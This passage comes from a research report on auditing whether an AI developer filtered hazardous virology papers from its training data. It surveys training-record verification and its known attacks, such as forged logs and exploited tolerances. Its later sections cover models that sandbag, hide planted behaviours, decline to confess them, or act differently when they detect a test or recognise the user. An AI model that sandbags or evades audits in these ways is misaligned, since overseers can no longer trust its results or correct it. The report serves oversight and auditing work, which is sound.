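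These documents came from 7,814 pairs, mostly research papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The team matched the two documents in each pair by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one of them at random. The model from the institute's original run, which used the same random seed, served as the reference.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents. In each pair, the team inserted one document once and found no sign that the model had been trained on either document before. Inserting a document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training on a document once clearly affects the model's predictions.

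That trace was usually too faint to identify a particular document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, the standard test caught only 3.8% of those inserted. A refined version, which allowed for how noisy each document's score was, caught 8.8%. Tests without a reference model caught at most 1.6%.

Even a 1% false positive rate is too high when few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 documents, and 200 of them were in the data. With a 1% false positive rate, the standard test would correctly flag about eight of those 200 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

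The test did better when Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, and much better when they combined the evidence from many documents. This table shows how the results depended on the reference model. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Reference model | Inserted documents caught, separate thresholds, 1% false positives | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
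|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint from before this stage | 2.8% | 87 |
| Run on the original data in a different order | 8.2% | 14 |
| Original run with the same seed | 16.5% | 13 |

Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With separate thresholds and the best reference model, the test detected 52% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the full-length research papers. Repetition also made documents easier to detect. In a separate group of research papers, the test detected 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though these percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. After the institute's full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

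The most worrying result for a virology audit is that the test falsely flagged papers the model had never seen. When the team compared 13 such papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test falsely indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. The model had probably become better at predicting research papers in general, since they made up 90% of the inserted text. Papers left out of the training data became more probable by 0.042 on the logarithmic scale of the loss, and inserting a paper added only another 0.023.

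An auditor who compared hazardous virology papers with ordinary web pages could make the same mistake. A model trained on plenty of harmless biology would predict the virology papers relatively well, so the filter would seem to have failed even if it had worked. The auditor would need to compare the virology papers with harmless papers that cover closely related subjects and were certainly not in the training data.

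The study covers one small model and one stage of its training, so the numbers may differ for a leading model. Its conditions were also better than most auditors could expect. Auditors would need the probability of every token, which a chat app doesn't show, and few developers publish enough for anyone to train a close reference model.

### Completing a text without having seen it

A model that recites a paper word for word wasn't necessarily trained on it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found that removing a passage from the training data doesn't always stop a model from completing it.

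Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of its training documents and recorded each time it produced the next 25 exactly. They deleted those 50-token passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models could complete about 1%.

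Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of the passages that the models could still complete, and found a near-copy of every one. A famous quotation, for example, may appear on many pages with slightly different punctuation. After the strictest deletion, most of the passages that the models could still complete were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively worked out a passage.

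This makes recitation weaker proof that a particular file was in the data, although a long and unusual passage is still good evidence that the data contained something very close to it. If the model recites a hazardous protocol, the virology filter has failed, whether the data contained the original paper or a copy with different punctuation. The developer might still say truthfully that it had removed the paper, and an auditor who searched the data for exact matches would agree. Searches of the data should therefore cover near-copies too.

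### Why absence is harder to show

An auditor can show that a filter missed something by finding one hazardous document in the training data or getting the model to recite one hazardous protocol, but to show that the filter missed nothing, the auditor would have to rule out every hazardous document, including those the audit team has never heard of.

A negative result from membership inference is very weak evidence that a document was not in the training data. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a paper was in the data, and the standard test from the OLMo 2 study comes back negative. The test misses 96.2% of documents that were in the data and gives a correct negative result for 99% of those that weren't, so the probability falls only to 49.3%. With the most sensitive version in the study, which detected 31.4% of the documents that were in the data, it falls to 41%.

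Testing a whole collection doesn't solve the problem either, because a fairly effective filter lets only a few hazardous documents through. If one hazardous paper in 20 got through, the average effect across the collection would be a twentieth as large as in the OLMo 2 study. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so the test would need about 400 times as many pairs, or roughly 5,000. The auditor would have to find that many hazardous virology papers and match each with a similar paper that was certainly not in the training data. Testing the model's knowledge of virology would be easier.

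## Checking the record of the training run

An auditor who has searched the hypothetical developer's dataset and found almost no hazardous virology still can't be sure that the developer trained the model on that dataset. The developer could train on an unfiltered collection and hand over a filtered one. Hashes in the training record don't prove which one it used, because the developer wrote the record. Repeating the whole run on the filtered data would cost about $100 million, and even a faithful repeat wouldn't reproduce the released weights exactly, because different chips round numbers differently.

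Cheaper methods have the developer log the run as it happens, so that a checker can test parts of the log.

### Replaying pieces of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the method on which most later ones build. They wanted the owner of a model to be able to prove that it had done the training, for example against a thief who claimed the weights. It works as follows:

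1. After every k training steps, or updates, the developer saves a checkpoint. It also logs the settings and the documents it used in each update.
2. The checker picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first one and repeats the k updates on the logged documents.
3. The checker measures the distance between the resulting weights and the second checkpoint, and accepts the segment if the distance is below a tolerance δ.

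The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so a replay differs slightly from the original run even when the record is accurate. The checker has to set the tolerance, δ, above these rounding differences but far below the distance between two separate runs of the same training.

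Storage limits how many checkpoints a developer can save. Suppose the invented developer used 10 million tokens per update, so training on 20 trillion tokens took 2 million updates. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the 300 billion weights takes 600 gigabytes. Saving a copy after every update would take 1.2 million terabytes. Saving one after every 1,000 updates would take 1,200 terabytes, and replaying the 1,000 updates between two copies would cost about $50,000.

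Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included several of the same people, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it can take much less. To save computation, the original method had the checker replay only the largest changes in the weights, on the theory that a fake log would contain a suspiciously large one. An attacker who knows this rule can arrange for the checker to replay only segments that will pass.

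An attacker can also exploit the tolerance, δ. One team published an attack in which the attacker invents a series of checkpoints so close together that each differs from the next by no more than δ. Fang and colleagues later found that this attack worked only with lax settings, such as segments of 100 updates and a tolerance of 10%. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. They concluded that nobody can prove a version of the method secure without a better understanding of how noise affects training.

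The method is also poorly suited to checking a claim that training data was filtered, because it was designed to catch a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer hiding unfiltered data has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend much more on a convincing log.

### Tying the random seed to the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed this more determined liar in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They defined a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker that particular data produced a given set of weights. Their version uses the checkpoints and replays from proof of learning and adds two tests.

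The first concerns the random seed, which the developer has to calculate from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents, H is a hash function, and r is a number the developer picks and can change to try several seeds. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing one character of one document gives unrelated weights and an unrelated order.

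Suppose the hypothetical developer trained on a collection that included 2,500 hazardous papers, then removed them from the list it gave the auditor. The shortened list would produce a different document order, which wouldn't match the saved checkpoints. The developer also has to fix the documents before it knows the starting weights, so it can't pick convenient weights or write documents designed to push them in a chosen direction.

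To see which order the developer really used, the checker relies on a side effect of training. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For a document d and a checkpoint W:

memorisation = average loss on documents held out of training − loss on d

If the model's average loss is 3.0 on held-out documents and 2.9 on a document it has just trained on, its memorisation of that document is the difference, 0.1. This rise in memorisation should appear at the checkpoint right after the segment in which the developer says it used the document. The checker can test this on 1% of the documents, without retraining the model.

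The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much of a segment the developer skipped. The checker finds the 10th percentile of the increase among held-out documents, then calculates what percentage of the segment's documents have a smaller increase. If the developer skipped half of the segment's documents, that half should behave like held-out documents, so at least 5% of the segment will be below the 10th percentile. If only 0.5% is, the developer skipped at most about 5%.

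Choi and colleagues tried this on a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to a billion weights. The tests detected logs that spliced two training runs together and logs with invented intermediate checkpoints. With a 1% sample, the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as training, not counting any segments the checker decides to replay.

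For the virology filter, however, the most likely deception is that the developer trained on everything it declared and also on some hazardous papers it didn't declare. The checker can't measure how well the model memorised papers the checker doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of a run, the memorisation test didn't detect it. But the weights had changed more than usual in that segment, so the checker would know to examine it, and a replay confirmed the discrepancy. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. Their procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can calculate a seed from answers the model hasn't written yet.

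### Fingerprints at every update

Both methods leave long gaps between checkpoints. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) replace most of the checkpoints with small fingerprints that a program records at every update. They designed the method so that researchers could prove which data they had used to train the models in their papers, but an auditor faces the same problem.

The program runs on the developer's own machines. For each update, it does the following:

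1. It records fingerprints of the weights and of the optimiser state (the running totals that help to decide how far to move each weight), along with hashes of the batch of documents.
2. The developer's software performs the update, and the program records the new fingerprints.
3. The program calculates a random-looking number between 0 and 1 from these entries and a secret. If the number is no greater than the replay probability p, it repeats the update with the declared code and documents and compares the results.
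4. It signs the entries and adds them to a hash chain like the one in an audit trail.

The program records the result of each update before choosing whether to replay it, so the developer can't cheat only on the updates that won't be replayed. The developer also can't keep restarting until its cheating goes unnoticed, because an abandoned run counts as a failure. Each signing key works for only one entry.

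An outside checker then reads the chain to confirm that the fingerprints at the end of each update match those at the start of the next, and that the released weights match a checkpoint in the chain. This takes little computing, because the replays, which take much more, happened during training. The replays also use the same chips and the same compiled code as the original updates, which avoids most of the noise that caused problems for proof of learning.

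The fingerprint of the weights is a hash of a set of weighted sums. For a row of 1,000 weights and 100 such sums with fixed, randomly chosen multipliers, Liu and Sharma prove that anyone who alters the row without changing any of the sums must alter at least 101 weights. A cheat therefore either changes the fingerprint or alters enough weights that a spot check has some chance of finding an altered one.

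A developer could also hide undeclared text inside the training code, where hashes of the documents would not reveal it. The program therefore measures the size of the compiled code and records its hash.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. With 1% of updates replayed, it almost always detected documents that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The memorisation test, which they ran for comparison, could not reliably detect the added documents. They also tried to evade the fingerprint by optimising a model against it, and the fingerprint detected every attempt they report.

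On the reference run, with 2.02 billion weights on two chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The same slowdown would add about $19 million to the invented model's $100 million bill. The slowdown might be different for that model, because the program does much of its work while chips wait for one another, which suits some set-ups better than others. Nobody has reported results for the tens of thousands of chips that train a leading model.

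### The odds of escaping

Suppose the program replays each update with probability p, and the developer falsifies k of them. If every replay of a false update exposes it, then:

chance that all k escape = (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.001, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 false updates all escape detection, and about a 0.7% chance that 5,000 do. The table also includes a much smaller number of false updates and gives the approximate cost of the replays for the invented model.

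| False updates | 0.1% replayed ($100,000) | 1% replayed ($1 million) | 10% replayed ($10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97.5% escape | 77.8% escape | 7.2% escape |
| 1,000 | 36.8% escape | 0.004% escape | Practically none |
| 5,000 | 0.7% escape | Practically none | Practically none |

The length of the run doesn't affect the chance of detection. Replaying 0.1% of updates is as likely to catch at least one of 5,000 false ones in a run of 10,000 updates as in a run of 2 million.

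The chance of detection depends on how many updates the developer has to falsify, and for a narrow subject the number may be small. Suppose the developer wants to include 50,000 hazardous papers of 5,000 tokens each. That is 250 million tokens, which fit into 25 updates of 10 million tokens. Replaying 1% of updates, the rate Liu and Sharma used, would miss all 25 more than three quarters of the time. If the papers were scattered over 25,000 updates instead, replaying even 0.1% would almost certainly expose them.

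Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared documents evenly over the run in their tests, so their high detection rates don't apply when a developer concentrates the documents in a few updates. It isn't clear how much virology a model would retain from 25 such updates, especially if they came early, but a developer could put them near the end. An auditor who cares about a small amount of dangerous text should ask for a replay rate nearer 10% than 1%. The auditor could also ask for ordinary checkpoints and look for unusual jumps.

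The formula also assumes that replaying a false update always exposes it. This is reasonable for ordinary undeclared documents, which change weights throughout the model and therefore change the fingerprint. A more careful cheat might make changes that leave the fingerprint and the optimiser state the same. The replay could then catch the false update only by comparing a single randomly chosen weight. If the hidden changes affected a tenth of the weights, the chance of catching each false update would fall from p to p/10. With p = 0.001, 1,000 such updates would all escape detection about 90% of the time, and 5,000 about 61%. Liu and Sharma's proof allows for even smaller hidden changes, so their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simple formula suggests, although nobody has shown a practical attack of this kind.

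### Forged data histories

A developer might also leave the checkpoints unchanged and lie about which documents it trained on, which is called data forging. The developer takes a real log, finds the batches that contain hazardous papers, and searches for batches of harmless papers that would have moved the weights in almost the same way. It then presents the harmless batches as the real ones.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses forged batches to contest evidence that a particular record was in the training data. Under proof of learning, a log is valid if every replayed step matches the logged result within a set tolerance. Anyone who can forge batches that meet this tolerance could therefore produce a valid log that omits the disputed record, even though the model had trained on it.

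Researchers dispute whether forgers can get that close in practice. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the noise from honest replays and compared it with the errors left by published forging methods. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than the noise, so a checker with a sensible tolerance would detect the forgery.

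When the forger replaced only one example in a batch of 100 and the model used bfloat16 (a low-precision number format that speeds up training), the errors were sometimes no larger than the noise. This case is closer to the virology problem, where one hazardous paper may be among thousands of harmless ones. Even in this case, the forger's results varied a lot between examples and between stages of training, and the forger would have to succeed every time the paper appeared. The largest model in these tests had under 6 million weights.

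Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues treat any difference as a sign of cheating, arguing that a replay with the original seed, software and hardware should match exactly. Suliman and colleagues got exact matches on the same type of chip after turning off a setting that chooses the fastest way to do each calculation. On a different type of chip the error rose to about one millionth, so a checker who had set the tolerance at one hundred-millionth, the usual noise on their own chip, would have rejected an honest developer.

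The dispute matters less if the developer has to commit to its documents before training. A forger works backwards from a finished run, and Choi and colleagues point out that replacing even one document would change the seed, and therefore the order of all the others. Forgery is a much greater concern for an auditor who arrives after training and finds no earlier commitment.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to make the tolerance harder to exploit. They compare gradients (the adjustments that training calculates for each weight before applying them) because later steps can shrink the traces of cheating. They first run honest training on different chips to learn how much the gradients normally vary, then reject any replay outside that range. With fixed training settings, the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments.

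OVIG caught every attack Su and colleagues tried, even with 2,000 updates between checkpoints. Proof of learning, the memorisation test and a third older scheme each missed an attack in at least one setting. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the honest runs needed to set the range. Su and colleagues designed it for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model, and the customer sets the range. If the auditor used it on the invented developer, the auditor would have to set the range, since the developer is under suspicion.

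### Removing the need to trust the software

The recording program is probably the weakest part of Training Witnesses. It runs on machines the developer controls, so a developer who could alter it could make it sign anything. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to make it hard to understand or modify, and explicitly assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour. They also try to stop the developer's code from interfering with the program while both are running, but describe this safeguard as "best-effort". These protections seem adequate against a student submitting a paper, but a large developer has skilled engineers, months to study the program and much more to gain.

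Liu and Sharma suggest replacing the scrambled program with a zero-knowledge proof, although the proof would be slower. Such a proof lets a developer convince anyone that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. The developer first publishes commitments to the weights and documents, then writes the whole calculation as equations that the true values satisfy. The checker sends random challenges, and a false value would fail almost all of them. Checking a sum with a billion terms takes about 30 short rounds.

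Early work on zero-knowledge proofs applied them mostly to the use of a finished model. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof for training a neural network, and Liu and Sharma put the time it takes at just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a developer with a valid proof can't have used documents forbidden by its declared policy, skipped or reordered updates, or changed the settings, except with negligible probability. The proof keeps the documents private, but its public part essentially contains the training procedure, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

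Proving that a training run was done as recorded still costs far too much for a leading model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one update takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. The updates were from a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights fixed. At the same ratio, proving the invented model's whole pretraining run would cost about $100 billion, and proving a random 0.1% of its updates would cost as much as training the model.

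Much of the computing and memory that a proof needs goes to accounting for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, a single update takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time. Proofs also use much wider numbers than AI chips are built to multiply. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but Liu and Sharma describe that work as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

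Trusted hardware is much faster. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't interfere with, and sign a report of what they ran with a secret key built in at the factory. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates both this approach and proofs of training as still needing research before regulators could rely on them. Attackers have repeatedly broken the sealed areas in Intel's processors. Ansari also writes that the protection on Nvidia's chips didn't yet cover jobs that use several chips at once, though this comes from an older source and Nvidia had said it would add support.

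Ansari describes a related proposal by Shavit in which the chips themselves would save and hash snapshots of the weights from time to time. Inspectors would then collect logs from a sample of chips and check whether the logs fit the developer's account of the run. This would help inspectors detect a run that the developer never mentioned, which no log kept by the developer can reveal.

| Method | Extra cost | Largest models tested | What the auditor has to trust |
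|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' tests | 1.3% of training, plus any replays | 1 billion weights | That the developer made no small additions |
| OVIG | 14.3% more computation | A fine-tuned Qwen3 model, among others | The range for honest noise, and most of the people doing the replays |
| Training Witnesses | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory on the reference run | 2 billion weights | The protected program, and the starting weights |
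| Zero-knowledge proof | About 1,000 times the update | 13 billion weights, light fine-tuning only | The cryptography |
| Trusted hardware | Low | No verified run of a leading model | The chip's manufacturer |

The developer could also use trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof to prove that filter 7 ran on every source in its register and produced the dataset with the published hash. But proving that a program ran correctly doesn't show that its inputs were good. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A trusted computer can guarantee that the report came from the named website, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, if the filter's keyword list contains no Russian terms, the filter will miss Russian papers even though the proof is valid.

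### Honest training with a misleading result

Some certification schemes focus on a property of the finished model, such as its accuracy, and use cryptography to keep the model and its training data private. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026) how a developer could pass such an audit without breaking the cryptography or departing from the declared training procedure.

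To trick the audit, the developer needs to know its test data in advance or guess it closely. The developer then designs training data that, with ordinary training, produces a model that does well on the test and badly elsewhere. One of Luck and colleagues' models scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new examples of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data didn't reveal the trick. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because the scheme's designers suggested using public test data.

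These attacks don't undermine a proof of which documents the developer used. They would matter if the invented developer had seen a virology exam in advance and then offered a cryptographic certificate that its model fails it. The developer could have trained the model to get those questions wrong while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact, and every record of the training would still be accurate. Luck and colleagues propose testing the model on fresh questions, chosen independently of the model and its training data. The auditor should therefore make the developer commit to the final weights before any of its staff see the exam.

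### Training that came before the record

Even a perfect record of one training run doesn't show what the model learned in earlier runs. Suppose the invented developer trains a model on unfiltered text, then uses its weights as the starting point for a second run on filtered text. Every entry in the second run's record would be true, but the model might still retain much of the virology it learned in the first run.

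Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights, because they want their system to work for fine-tuning, which begins from an existing model. They assume that the checker has a copy of the starting weights and could tell by inspecting them whether the developer had hidden a lot of information there. That is optimistic for a model with billions of weights, because nobody can find out whether a model knows virology by reading its weights. The checker would have to test what the starting model knows, and it is hard to know whether a model that fails to answer lacks the knowledge or is refusing.

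For pretraining, the method of Choi and colleagues lets an auditor regenerate the starting weights from a seed and confirm that they are random. For later stages, the auditor needs an unbroken series of records going back to that random start, in which the final weights of each stage match the starting weights of the next. A developer that builds on someone else's open-weight model usually can't supply such a series.

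Reinforcement learning is another possible gap. Training Witnesses records each batch when the developer uses it, so in principle it could include answers the model wrote a moment earlier. But Liu and Sharma tested only ordinary language-model training and leave other kinds of work for later. The chain would show which answers the model trained on, but an auditor would also want proof of where those answers and their rewards came from.

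### An absent text and an absent subject

Training Witnesses also allows a checker to ask whether a particular text was in the training data, without seeing the data. For every stretch of L consecutive tokens in a batch, the program records a short number:

h = (t₁ × aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂ × aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L) mod q

Here t₁ to t_L are the tokens written as numbers, a and q are fixed, and "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q. With L = 3, a = 10 and q = 97, the tokens 3, 1, 4 give 314 mod 97, which is 23. The tokens 3, 1, 5 give 24. A real system uses a far larger q, so that different stretches rarely share a number. The checker calculates the number for each stretch of L tokens in a hazardous paper and looks for it in the chain. If none of these numbers appear, and the chain is sound, no stretch of L tokens from that paper was in the declared training data.

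This is a much stronger result than a negative from membership inference, which barely changes the odds that a document was absent. It is what a researcher needs to show that a model never trained on a published set of test questions. But like an exact-match search of the data, it misses near-copies and summaries, since changing one token in every stretch of L tokens leaves no match. It also misses any paper that the checker didn't think to look up.

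The hypothetical developer claimed to have removed a subject. Somebody still has to read or classify the documents to check that claim, because a list of hashes can't define a subject. The chain makes this work worth doing because it lets the auditor confirm that the documents being examined are the ones recorded in the training run. If the developer shows the auditor only the hashes, the auditor can check for hazardous papers they already have copies of, but not for any others.

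## Testing the finished model

Even if the hypothetical developer could account for every document in its training data, the model might still have inferred hazardous facts from harmless ones. The auditor has to test the model itself to find out what it can do.

### Asking questions

With black-box access, the auditor can send the model a fixed set of questions or use red-teaming, in which people or programs search for requests that get past the safeguards. A question set gives a failure rate that someone else can reproduce. Red-teaming finds failures that nobody thought to put in a question set, but it doesn't give a meaningful rate, because testers drop the approaches that the safeguards block and repeat the ones that get through.

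Suppose the auditor sends the virology app n hazardous requests and gets no hazardous answers. As with an empty sample of documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 requests. This is because, for a small failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

A rate of 0.3% may still be too high, because someone who sends 1,000 requests would have a 95% chance of getting at least one hazardous answer. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the auditor would need 300,000 requests without a failure, and someone would have to check the answers.

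The trials also have to be independent. Anthropic's refusal test of Claude Haiku 5.5 used 61 requests, each repeated ten times. If a model passed all 610 trials of such a test but tended to treat the same request the same way each time, the upper bound on its failure rate would be closer to 3/61, or 5%, than to 3/610, or 0.5%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to requests like those tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI when a user asked. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. If an auditor writes all 1,000 virology requests in polite scientific English, the bound holds only for requests in that style, and an attacker will try others.

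### Who seems to be asking

A model's answers can also depend on who sends the request. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The researchers gave Claude models 280 user identities through the coding tool Claude Code, which normally shows the model the user's email address. A quarter were well-known people in AI. The others were invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity.

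The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

On borderline harmful requests, the task most like a virology audit, Claude refused well-known people in AI about as often as anyone else, but some individuals had much larger effects. It gave substantive help 8.1 percentage points more often than average to Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 13 points less often to the linguist Emily Bender. An auditor whose name the model recognises could therefore get a higher or lower failure rate than ordinary users would.

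The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, and 22 were less confident about their own behaviour when Askell seemed to be asking than they were with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16 of them, and no model showed a significant difference in the other direction.

Reading a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect this. The user's identity appeared in 64% of GLM-4.6's reasoning and 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but in less than 3% of the reasoning from the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

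Models can also respond to signs that they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well in all six models. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives evidence that models can act on this difference, which the classifier result alone doesn't prove. Most models in that study showed little sign of suspecting a test. When the researchers added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, the measured bias fell greatly in almost every model.

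An auditor can reduce the problem by using ordinary-looking accounts and measure it by repeating some requests under their real name. Researchers disagree about how much more is possible. In Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo recommends sampling the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. He says of the wider difficulty, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

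### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter.

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate how each small change to a request would affect the answer, and use this to search for requests that cause failures instead of guessing at them. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models came from running such a search on an open-weight model and then trying the results on the closed one.

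The tester can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which sometimes triggers a failure more easily than any text would. If the model still behaves well, the tester has stronger evidence that no ordinary request will cause that failure.

White-box access also lets a tester look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals. A white-box tester can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the probe can't predict the user's politics, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to match them.

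The developer can let an auditor run these white-box tests without handing over the weights, by keeping them on its own servers and providing a remote interface. However, Casper and colleagues consider the design of a secure and flexible interface an open problem.

For the virology model, the main kinds of test support these conclusions:

| What the tester can do | What a bad result means | What a clean result means |
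|---|---|---|
| Send requests to the live app | The product gives out hazardous virology | Failures are rare for similar requests, for whatever reason |
| Send requests with refusals and classifiers removed | The model has the knowledge | The model doesn't readily show the knowledge, but may still have it |
| Read internal activity | The model carries information about the subject | These probes found nothing in these parts of the model |
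| Fine-tune the model | The ability can return at a known cost | This amount and kind of training didn't restore it |
| Inspect data and training records | The filter missed hazardous text | The search found none, but the model might still work out the facts |

### How auditors do when somebody knows the answer

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

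The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped with some models but not others, and one designed to push the models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

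Sheshadri and colleagues measured what one agent could do with current tools, while Casper and colleagues argue about what white-box access makes possible, so their conclusions may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. The agent sometimes used a tool too little or couldn't separate useful results from noise. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of the white-box tools. The black-box tools also needed more control over the conversation than a chat app gives its users.

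The best tool found a planted behaviour in more than 80% of attempts when the researchers had trained the models on documents describing it, but much less often when they had trained them on example conversations. An auditor's success on planted behaviours is therefore a poor guide to the chance of finding one that arose by accident.

Fine-tuning, which the agent couldn't use, may be the most useful part of white-box access. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that adjusts only a small part of the model. It brought out the planted behaviour in all seven AuditBench models the researchers tried. They had first excluded six others that didn't show their behaviour clearly enough, so the method may work less well on subtle behaviours.

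Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a test closer to the virology problem. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two.

In the first phase, the auditors could question the models and read their internal activity, but not train them. They spent up to 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than coin flips would get on average. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The honest ones had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, which made them look suspicious.

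In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. But the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, because honest models sometimes improved too. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on other kinds of task didn't remove it, so an auditor would need a correct example from the subject being tested.

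These numbers are rough because they come from only one pair of teams and a few models. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for some other reason. Still, the result is encouraging for a virology audit, since one worked example can't teach a model virology. If a model's score rose from 30% to 80% after a single example, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already. A rise of a few points could just mean that it had learned how to format its answers.

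### Missing knowledge or suppressed knowledge

If the virology model still does badly with its refusals removed, the auditor has to work out whether it lacks the knowledge or suppresses it. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score calculated from a model's outputs can distinguish the two.

The proof starts with any model that passes the output tests, such as one retrained without the unwanted data. It adds the original model's internal features to one layer and connects them to the output with weights of zero. The combined model gives exactly the same answers as the model that passed, so it gets the same score on every output test. But it still contains all the information in the original features, and someone with the weights could recover it.

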